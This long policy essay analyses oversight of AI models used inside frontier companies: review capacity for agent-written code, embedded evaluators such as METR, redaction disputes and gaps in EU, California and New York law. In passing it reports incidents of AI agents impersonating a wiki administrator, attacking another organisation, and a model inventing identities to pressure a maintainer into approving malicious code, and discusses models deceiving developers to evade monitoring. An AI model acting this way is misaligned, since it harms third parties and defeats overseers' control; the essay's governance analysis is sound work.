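If staff and agents produce 1,000 changes a day, the 20 reviewers can read 36% of them. If agents raise the output to 8,000, the same reviewers can read only 4.5%. (Code merged per engineer at Anthropic also rose eightfold, measured in lines rather than separate changes.) Reading all 8,000 would take about 445 reviewers. The 20 could cover them all by spending 54 seconds on each, but that is hardly enough time to understand a reward calculation.

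Sorting the changes helps if few of them need close attention. Suppose 240 of the 8,000 changes (3%) could shape the successor in ways that are hard to notice. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each takes 80 of the team's 120 hours, which leaves enough time to sample 120 of the other 7,760, about 1.5%. But 20 minutes is short for reviewing a change to a reward. If each of the 240 needs an hour, the team needs twice the time it has before sampling any of the others.

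Reviewers save more time by approving a class of changes than by reading individual ones faster. For example, a person could approve a rule that lets agents merge any speedup whose results exactly match the old code's, and then review only the exceptions. That person is still responsible for what the rule lets through, so the rule needs an expiry date, like any other standing permission.

### Sampling and automated review

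A random sample is good at finding repeated faults and poor at finding rare ones. If reviewers read a share f of all changes and k changes contain the same fault, the chance that they read at least one of those is

1 − (1 − f)^k

With the 4.5% sample, reviewers have a 4.5% chance of seeing a single faulty change. If 50 changes contain the same fault, the chance of seeing at least one rises to 90%. Both figures assume that reviewers recognise the fault when they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, the chances fall to about 2% and 68%. Sampling is therefore useful for catching repeated faults, such as an agent that keeps skipping a check. It offers almost no protection against one wrong line in the reward code, so every change to that code needs review.

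The sample also has to be random and hidden from the agents until they finish. If agents can predict which changes people will read, the sample is weak evidence about the rest.

Automated review can read everything, and it finds faults that skilled people miss. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught a third of past claude.ai bugs and missed the rest. The bugs it would have caught had all got past the engineers who wrote the code, whom Anthropic ranks among the best in the world at building such systems.

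Those bugs also caused visible failures on a website, and nobody can calculate a similar catch rate for faults in rewards or data filters that nobody noticed. The number of changes is also a problem. If it rises eightfold while the share with faults stays the same, an added automated reviewer has to catch seven of every eight faults to keep the number that get through from rising. If it catches one third, more than five times as many faults get through as before.

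The automated reviewer can help direct human attention, but it should not be the only guide, because people would then never see the faults it overlooks. It may also flag more changes than people can read. If it flagged just 5% of 8,000 changes, people would have 400 to read and time for 360. A sensible arrangement would give most human hours to top-tier changes and serious flags, and reserve a fixed share, perhaps a tenth, for a random sample of the changes the automated reviewer passed. The faults people find in that sample give an estimate of what it misses.

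### When approval becomes routine

Reviewers can stop paying attention even when they have enough time. Each reviewer in the example reads 18 changes a day. If one change in a thousand has a serious fault, she sees one about every eleven weeks. Her approvals are nearly always right and colleagues are waiting, so she has good reasons to go faster. If she stopped reading carefully, the company's records would still show a human signature on every important change.

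The number of rejections doesn't show how carefully reviewers are checking the work. A low number could mean that the work is good or that nobody is reading it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that frequent stops are just as ambiguous, since they can come from alert reviewers or from careless work earlier on. They consider it more informative to count the decisions that changed after a challenge. The challenge has to come before the decision is final, because an objection recorded afterwards could not have affected it.

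A company can measure reviewers' attention directly by planting known faults in changes that cannot reach a real training run. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, their estimated detection rate is 60%, but with so few trials the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Reviewers should know about these tests, as airport baggage screeners know about theirs, and the company should not punish them for a single miss. A falling detection rate probably means they have too much to read.

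Senior people also need practice using their powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An executive who has never halted a training run may hesitate in the same way. Rehearsing a halt, and timing how long the run takes to stop, would show that the power works and make the first real halt less dramatic.

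### What companies do now

Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally, a process its August risk report discusses in its analysis of misaligned models. The report also lists reviews of proposed code changes among the measures that can block an action. A separate review before internal deployment is important because it lets the company test whether a model is fit for internal work without waiting for a release decision. How much protection this review gives depends on whether the reviewers can refuse approval and whether it covers early versions as well as finished ones.

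Anthropic uses some of its models internally more than others. Mowshowitz notes that, according to the August report, Model 1, which was broadly similar to Claude Mythos 5, was not expected to be widely used inside or outside the company. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that staff used the more capable Model 2 heavily for tasks such as writing software and automating engineering. The model that most needed a careful decision was therefore also the most useful for building its successor.

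According to Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, its internal Stress-Testing Team could read the passages withheld from the public. The company rated the overall risk as very low, but said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. A team that can read everything can challenge such a judgement properly. To slow the company down, it would also need the right to delay the decision until someone has answered its objections in writing.

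Anthropic also asked Claude to review a draft of the August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to its Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and began by disclosing the model's own conflict of interest. No person could compare a long draft with so many internal records in that time, so this is a good way to search for omissions. It would still be a poor basis for approval, because a Claude model may have the same blind spots as the models under assessment and can't be held accountable for a wrong decision.

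Outside review has so far come too late to act as approval. METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October, two months after the Risk Report and well after staff had begun to rely on Model 2. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no leading developer that had described who outside the company can stop anything.

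Management can stop work. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in July and had done so again by late September. Those pauses are evidence that a halt is practical at a frontier company, and OpenAI stayed in business after two within three months. A published list of the conditions for restarting would let employees and outsiders judge whether the company had met them before it resumed training.

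Boards of directors may want such records for their own protection. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) argues that directors of companies that use self-improving AI already risk liability under the duty of oversight in Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies. Directors can't oversee a decision to use a new model to develop its successor if they never learn of it. The person who approves internal deployment could send the board a short notice each time, with any objections attached.

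## Letting outsiders see inside the company

A company's directors can ask for its records to find out why it started using a new model internally, but scientists, journalists and most officials can't. They learn about the development loop from what the company publishes, from evaluators it lets in, and from incidents or employees that reveal something.

| Channel | What it reveals | Who controls it | How it fails |
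|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | Trends in automation, code and computing power | The company | Nobody outside checks them |
| Outside review of a risk report | Whether the company's argument holds up | The company chooses the evidence, and the reviewer writes the verdict | The reviewer may not learn what the company left out |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal records, tools and staff opinion | The evaluator does the analysis, but the company grants access and may redact | The company can end the access, or remove the evidence from the published version |
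| Incident reports | What has already gone wrong | Usually the company, which finds out first | Reports come late or not at all |
| Protected disclosure by staff | What the company omitted or hid | The employee | Fear of reprisal, and a view of only part of the work |

### Published figures and reviewed reports

Some figures can come only from the company, such as how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes. But Tom's Hardware noted that the numbers in Anthropic's June essay were self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after the company began the process of going public.

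A risk report gives outsiders more to test because it has to make an argument, and it can reveal mistakes they would never have found. Anthropic's August report disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months. The Next Web considered this the most serious item in the report, though most of the press led with something else. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these reports, was impressed by how much alarming material the company had volunteered, but only on the presumption that it had not silently left out the worst.

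A reviewer can test that presumption only as far as the company allows. For Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR saw drafts with and without the redactions and received further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 report. That report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey results that readers could not see, but METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

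### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as its own risk staff. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace, which ran from August to October 2026, shows how much such an arrangement depends on its terms.

Anthropic did not pay METR, which relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies. METR also refuses gifts made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies, so Claude, Anthropic's model, presumably did some of the data analysis on Anthropic's records.

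METR had broad but not unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, and it interviewed about fifteen people. That is enough to learn what is common knowledge among researchers, but it can miss what only a few employees know. If one employee in twenty knows of a serious problem, fifteen interviews with randomly chosen staff have a 54% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^15). If only one in 200 knows, the chance is 7%. The person interviewed still has to bring up the problem, and the odds get worse if the company picks the interviewees.

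Anthropic and METR had also planned to check how the company divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The company's published estimate that safety research gets about 6% therefore still lacks outside confirmation.

One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR's conflicts of interest extend well beyond this case. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR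 to withdraw from such work. The comparison is fair for a formal audit, but it is less damaging to a published investigation, provided that readers can examine the evidence themselves.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published, and METR could not overrule it. But METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to report that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, which readers could not otherwise have known. METR also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The items it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

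Redaction had mattered much less in METR's earlier work. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it withheld material including longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. Sato, a METR researcher, wrote that none of the omissions affected the conclusions or tone. The subject probably explains the difference. An evaluator can describe a model's behaviour without explaining how to build the model, but evidence about why research has sped up often also shows how to speed it up.

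### Weighing secrecy against the need to check

Anthropic says the redacted information "could accelerate other AI developers", which is a serious reason to withhold it. If the worry is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing a method that helps every company move faster would make things worse.

The reason is stronger for some of the evidence than for the rest. A rival could copy a training method, and it might learn from a list of Anthropic's bottlenecks which problems to solve first. It couldn't copy anything from an estimate that algorithms had become, say, four times as efficient in a year, though it might learn that a large gain was possible. Forecasts probably matter more to investors than to a rival's engineers, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time. None of this shows that the company misused its right to cut material. But it alone decided what to cut, so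 outsiders can't tell whether it cut more than it needed to.

The evidence was also ambiguous. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Competent readers could therefore reach different verdicts, which makes it more important that others can check the evidence, even if the first reader is trustworthy.

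*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the general case for publishing such evidence. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, so investigators should concentrate on producing evidence. If that evidence were published, outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra adds that competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing it privately is so difficult. Redactions meant to keep rivals from speeding up can therefore also prevent them from improving their safety.

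In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) discusses a far more radical proposal from the AI Futures Project, under which everyone could see anything that any AI researcher can see. That would end the dispute over redactions, but no company is likely to accept it unless its rivals do too.

METR has published a more modest proposal for better informing the public about the risk of people losing control of AI systems. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises METR's case for disclosing more about training and internal capabilities, including those of models never released to the public. Material too sensitive to publish could go to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR concedes that disclosure requirements could expose competitive information or give developers a reason not to look for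 risks.

Government readers could study the full version and publish a short statement saying whether they agree with the evaluator. The UK's AISI has the technical staff for this, but it helps fund METR, so its agreement would carry less weight than agreement from a body with no such tie. A second evaluator could do the same job if it wrote down its conclusion before seeing the first one's. Because the evidence allows several readings, agreement between two separate readers would be informative.

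Each outsider who can read a company's internal information is also another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried in May to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

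Agreed summaries avoid this risk. The company and the evaluator could settle which results to report as ranges before the work begins. If one indicator were reported as 1.7 to 2.3, readers could see that it was near a threshold of two without learning the exact estimate or how anyone calculated it. The format has to be agreed this early because a company that has seen the result will know which format makes it look best.

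Redactions could also expire after a year unless the company gives a new reason for each one. If research is about twice as fast as before, trade secrets should go out of date faster too. The redacted material would come out too late to affect the decision at hand, but it would let outsiders find out whether the evaluator's judgement had been sound. An evaluator who expects that has a good reason to be careful.

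### Other companies and the shortage of evaluators

On 15 October, Anthropic announced a continuing arrangement with the third-party evaluator METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six people from the evaluator METR staff-like access", 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

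Amodei had promised this in September. He wanted evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Assessing pipelines matters most for the development loop, since a fault in a data filter may be invisible in the finished model. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't send its supervisor home, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there. That is correct, and METR has acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. It published the criticism anyway, which suggests that an evaluator without authority can still be somewhat useful. Amodei now wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, which could answer Gyges's objection.

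OpenAI has allowed a shorter and narrower exercise. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks in July and August when one person from METR and one from Redwood Research tried to find weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its agents. They could read the company's internal code, its documentation and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They gave OpenAI their full findings in a 61-page private report. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. A right to return and test the fixes would have allowed METR to do so.

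Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that looked at the risk of companies' own agents acting against them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers one month of it. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning, as backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR used. Except where METR noted otherwise, nothing the companies withheld was important to its conclusions. A joint report makes it harder for one company to refuse a question that its competitors have answered. But a report on a single month goes out of date quickly and is a much weaker check than an outside team that stays at the company.

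There are too few people to put such teams everywhere. METR lists 25 technical staff apart from its leadership, so teams of six at four companies would take all but one of them. *The situation we are in* quotes METR as saying that it and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" and are struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. Money is only part of the problem. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but a new recruit still needs time to learn how a frontier company works.

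Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company. These requirements are hard to meet together, because many people who understand frontier training learned it at a frontier company and may still own its shares. A large consulting firm can supply more staff, but it may have other business with AI companies and fewer people who know how model tests go wrong. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would also ease the shortage of qualified evaluators, since a less experienced team could rerun tests designed by specialists.

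### Incidents and staff disclosure

Unlike forecasts and surveys, incident reports show what has happened. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR staff and a Redwood Research contractor examined how the agents had reasoned and worked together. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes its methods in an appendix but does not include the prompts or code used in the analysis. Cotra, one of the three, says a careful reader's interpretation should be about as good as her own.

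Companies can also stay silent for a long time. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, once posing as an administrator by replacing one letter of the name with a Cyrillic one. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before it became public. The incidents most relevant to the development loop are the easiest to keep quiet. If a faulty grader spoils a successor's training, there is no victim outside the company who may notice and complain, as there is when agents attack another organisation.

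Incidents also happen during evaluators' own tests. Bot Mutiny reports that during a cybersecurity test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 invented human identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI published an account and said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. Evaluators that expect prompt reports from companies should report their own incidents promptly too.

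Employees can reveal things missing from all of these reports, such as a test that managers changed after a bad result or an objection that was dropped from a summary. The company doesn't control this channel, but it has considerable influence over the people who might use it. They may own its shares, have signed confidentiality agreements and need a reference for their next job. If only four people had access to a document, anonymity offers little protection. An employee who sees only part of the work may also mistake a harmless decision for a cover-up, or the reverse.

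Embedded evaluators can make disclosure safer and more accurate. Employees often know which records matter but can't publish them, and an evaluator with access to thousands of records may not know which to open. If employees can speak to the evaluator in confidence, the evaluator can examine the relevant records as part of its ordinary work and report what they contain without revealing who pointed to them. Employees still need legal protection, because the company may guess who spoke to the evaluator.

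### What an evaluator needs in writing

Before starting, an evaluator should have a signed agreement that covers these points:

- The questions it will answer. If the company later drops one, the evaluator may publish that fact and the company's reason.
- The systems, records and internal models it can use, and for how long, with a log of every request the company refuses.
- Its right to choose whom it interviews, without managers present, and a promise that nobody will suffer for talking to it.
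- Who pays its staff, and the value of any free model use, equipment or office space.
- Which shares, job offers and personal relationships its staff must disclose, and how long they must wait before working for the company.
- Its right to publish its conclusions by a fixed date without the company's approval.
- The permitted grounds for redaction, a stated reason for each cut, a date when it expires, and a named outsider who settles disputes.
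- Its right to disclose how far its conclusions depend on evidence that the company removed.
- Whom it must tell, and how quickly, if it finds an immediate danger or causes an incident itself.
- How it will protect the company's secrets, and what it will do after a breach.
- Its right to return and test any repair that the company says it has made.
- The notice the company must give before ending access, and the evaluator's right to publish what it has found by then.

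## What existing law requires of models used inside a company

An evaluator working under contract sees only what the company has agreed to show. A law can require disclosure without the company's consent, but product laws mostly take effect when a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this to three assumptions: that development ends before use begins, that the danger comes from customers' use, and that duties should therefore start at release. None of these assumptions holds for a model that helps to build its successor.

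Release also brings in information from customers who complain, researchers who run tests, and rivals who look for faults. A model used only by its maker produces no such information, although it may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than a public one. A model can stay internal for months. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch, and that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. They expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because release would help competitors.

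Three sets of rules nevertheless reach some internal use. The table gives their main terms as of December 2026.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with over 10^25 operations | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million too | As in California, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
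| What sets off a duty | Mainly placing a model on the EU market; some duties apply throughout development and use | "Extensive" internal use, the end of each quarter, or an incident | As in California |
| Report on internal use | Risk framework; detailed Model Report once a model is on the market | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The same summary, but the regulator must agree to any other schedule |
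| Who receives it | European AI Office | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | An office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence |
| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, in the Act as adopted in 2024 | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

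### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet these requirements. Regulators presume that companies that follow the Code comply with the Act, while other companies have to demonstrate compliance another way.

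As written, the Code covers internal use fairly well. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines "use" to include the developer's own use and lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Companies that sign must run light evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose, and may continue to develop or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also send the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, a high-level description of how they manage risk, within five business days of approving it.

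A framework describes procedures, so an official who reads one learns little about any particular model. The Model Report is far more informative because it contains test results with sample outputs, the company's reasons for accepting the risk, and a description of how the model has helped develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the company does not have to provide this report until it places the model on the market.

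It is disputed whether the Act applies to a model that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper argue that it usually does. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which would include an internal research agent. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system in service. Kwon and Casper also doubt that the exemption for systems built solely for scientific research covers AI that speeds up commercial development.

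However, Recital 97 also exempts some purely internal uses, so a developer can reasonably argue that its internal model is exempt. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators mainly receive the high-level framework for internal-only systems. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of the recital, since a model that counts as being on the market should also have a Model Report. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a company that prefers to disclose less can adopt the narrower reading.

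Incident reporting does not depend on release in the same way. Recital 115 of the EU AI Act refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A recall has no effect on a model that nobody outside the company has, but a request for information could reveal a good deal if officials know enough to make one.

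### California and New York

SB 53 explicitly requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers (text reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). The developer must follow the framework and must not make materially false statements about it. But Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state sets a minimum standard for what the framework promises, so a company that promises little can comply easily.

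The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of what matters in the development loop. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or evading control. Neither a data filter that makes the next model overconfident nor a doubling in the pace of research would normally qualify. The risk must also be "foreseeable" and "material". In the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Borgia, a partner at the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says these words give companies flexibility to set aside risks they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable.

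Both states define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company does not have to publish a transparency report on a model it uses only internally. Giving an outside evaluator access to the model does not count as deployment either. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to California's bill replaced public disclosure of internal risk assessments with confidential summaries. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

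Both laws require a developer to report a model that deceives it in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt. This requirement is directly relevant to AI research, but it applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer decides whether the increase was material, and it may be the only party that knows anything happened.

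Employees could correct such a bad decision, but SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. These staff may report to the state attorney general, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates on any investigation. An engineer on the data team who notices a suspicious change to a test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

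Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, differs from SB 53 mainly in giving the regulator more power. Large developers must file a statement identifying themselves, their owners and their contacts, and renew it every two years. The new office may also write rules that require additional reporting. The act has no whistleblower section.

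The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as "large", earns $1 million in about eighteen hours. A developer with $20 billion earns that much in under half an hour. By comparison, 3% of the second company's turnover would be $600 million. Bad publicity may deter a company more than the state fines do, but a breach involving a confidential summary might never become public.

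### The gaps found in January 2026

Kwon and Casper found three problems with the rules, which largely remain: their scope is unclear, their assessments are too infrequent for systems that change all the time, and they give regulators no independent way to learn which internal models exist.

The word "extensively" is the clearest example of the state laws' unclear scope. Both laws require a company's framework to cover how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, but neither defines the term. It could refer to hours of use, the number of staff using the model, or how much the company relies on the results. New York's amendments did not define it, despite the governor's complaint about specificity. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to several definitions each year, starting by January 2027. Those definitions include "frontier model" and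 the two kinds of developer, but not "deploy" or "extensively".

The second problem also persists. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every night and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be considerably more capable, but if the company treats each change as minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything new between quarterly summaries. The Code is better in principle because it ties new assessments to changes in a model's abilities, tools or use, but the company still judges whether a change is material. Delaney and colleagues suggest a firmer standard, which no law requires, under which a developer would update the regulator within 14 days whenever a model's means, motive or opportunity to cause harm had increased.

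Regulators' access to information has improved slightly. The Commission can now use its enforcement powers, and New York will have a list of large developers from January. The list will name companies but not their internal models, so officials may still not know which models to ask about. Both states still receive summaries without the underlying data, and neither law provides a way to verify them. New York's rulemaking power is the most promising remedy, because the office could require more detail without new legislation.

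### Eight months with an unreleased model

These duties can require little of a company, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. From January to August 2027, staff in San Francisco, New York and Paris use it to write training code, choose data and draft tests for its successor. The company never releases the model. It has signed the Code, sells an older model in Europe and sends its state summaries at the end of each quarter. The table includes the European duties on the assumption that the Act covers the unreleased model, which the company could dispute.

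| Month | What the model does | What the company owes | What no one outside is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Starts writing training code | A risk review under its state frameworks, if it considers the use "extensive"; a New York statement naming the company; light evaluations under the Code | That the model exists |
| February | Starts choosing the successor's data | Nothing new, unless the company considers the wider role a material change | Which data the model keeps or discards |
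| March | Rewrites some of the data | First confidential summary to each state | The test results behind the summaries |
| April | Drafts tests for the successor | Nothing new, on the same condition as in February | That one model shapes both the data and the tests |
| May | Continues; staff find that its tests miss a fault in its data | No incident report, since the fault injured nobody and involved no deception | The fault, and whether anyone fixed it |
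| June | Revises the training code before the main run | Second summary to each state; probably a six-monthly EU update on the older, public model | How much of the training program AI wrote |
| July | Monitors the successor's main training run | A decision under the Code that the risks are acceptable | The evidence for that decision |
| August | Helps test the successor, then goes out of use | Nothing new; the next summaries are due in September | The model's full record |

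Each state receives two summaries over the eight months, the first only after three months of use. That first summary may also contain very little about the successor, because a company can describe the risk of cyberattacks in detail without mentioning who chose the training data. The public can read the company's general framework but learns nothing about this model.

The fault that staff find in May is the event a regulator would most want to know about, because it means the successor's tests and data share a blind spot. No law requires the company to report the fault. If the model had instead deceived staff to get around their monitoring, and this had materially raised catastrophic risk, the company would have to tell New York within 72 hours and California within 15 days.

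The AI Office might get a hint from the June update on the older model, which has to describe, at a high level, how the company plans to develop that model over the next six months, including with other AI models. A cautious lawyer could meet this requirement with one sentence.

The company must disclose more if it releases the successor in September. It must then publish transparency reports in both states and give the AI Office a Model Report that outlines how it developed the successor. But the Code's specific requirement to describe a model's use in developing other models applies to the model covered by the report, which here is the successor, not the retired model that helped to build it. The company could mention the retired model's role in a general phrase about AI assistance and leave out the fault found in May.

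Small changes to the example would reduce the company's duties further. If the eight months had run from May to December 2026, New York's act would not yet have applied. If the company developed and ran the model only in California, New York's act would not apply in 2027 either, and the argument that the company had put the model into service in the EU would be much weaker.

### Comparison with hazardous products

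Other industries face rules well before they sell anything. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) compared several of these industries in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer on internal deployment from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. They judged biological agents and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides to be most like AI, because the harm from these products can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. The rules for all three include risk assessment with official oversight, disclosure of safety information to selected authorities, and limits on who may handle the product inside the organisation.

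In the United States, a laboratory must register with the federal government before it holds certain dangerous pathogens, and the people who handle them need individual clearance. A manufacturer generally has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it begins making a new chemical for commercial use. A company usually needs a permit for large field trials of an unregistered pesticide.

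In the eight-month example, a register like the one for pathogens would list the model and the staff with access to it before work began in January. If the company had to give 90 days' notice, as for chemicals, a regulator would learn about the model in early October 2026 rather than at the end of the following March.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Chemical law exempts small quantities made only for research, on the sensible assumption that a small amount exposes few people. AI models have no equivalent of a small quantity, because a company can run a single model as tens of thousands of agents at once. A model may also change quickly after its assessment, unlike a chemical. Toxicologists have standard tests for many hazards, but tests for AI models keep becoming inadequate as the models grow more capable.

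Containment also works differently, because laboratory rules aim largely to keep a pathogen from escaping, while a faulty AI model can do damage through its successor even if it never leaves the company. A register of models and their users would therefore need to record what the models' output goes into. The waiting period is the hardest rule to apply to AI, since 90 days is a long time in AI research and the company would want to use the model throughout. Stix and colleagues recommend a lighter requirement, under which selected government agencies would receive a system card before internal use begins.

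### The case for leaving internal research alone

The most serious objection to regulating internal research concerns trade secrets. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) accept in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that disclosures could alert competitors to a coming training run or a new use for AI. Revealing a large shift towards internal AI research could also push rivals to speed up their own. They propose short delays before publication, summarised figures, and private reports for the rest. Both states already exempt internal-use reports from their public-records laws and restrict which officials may see them.

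Reporting confidentially to a regulator addresses the objection to publication better than the objection to any disclosure, because a government office that held every frontier company's secrets would be a bigger target for hackers than any single evaluator. Regulators therefore have good reason to collect facts about oversight rather than technical methods. For example, a regulator can learn what share of changes to the training program a human expert reviewed without learning what the changes were. This share is one of the disclosures Charnock and colleagues suggest.

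Compliance also takes money and, more importantly, the time of safety staff who could be testing models. It is hard to run demanding tests of AI agents reliably, and a company may have dozens of short-lived internal versions. Delaney and colleagues would let a company report on its highest-risk model and explain why the argument also applies to similar ones. Charnock and colleagues suggest new test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, and note that companies already run such tests for public releases. The revenue threshold exempts small firms from the quarterly summaries. For companies above the threshold, compliance seems inexpensive compared with training a frontier model, as long as regulators do not ask for a full report on every minor version.

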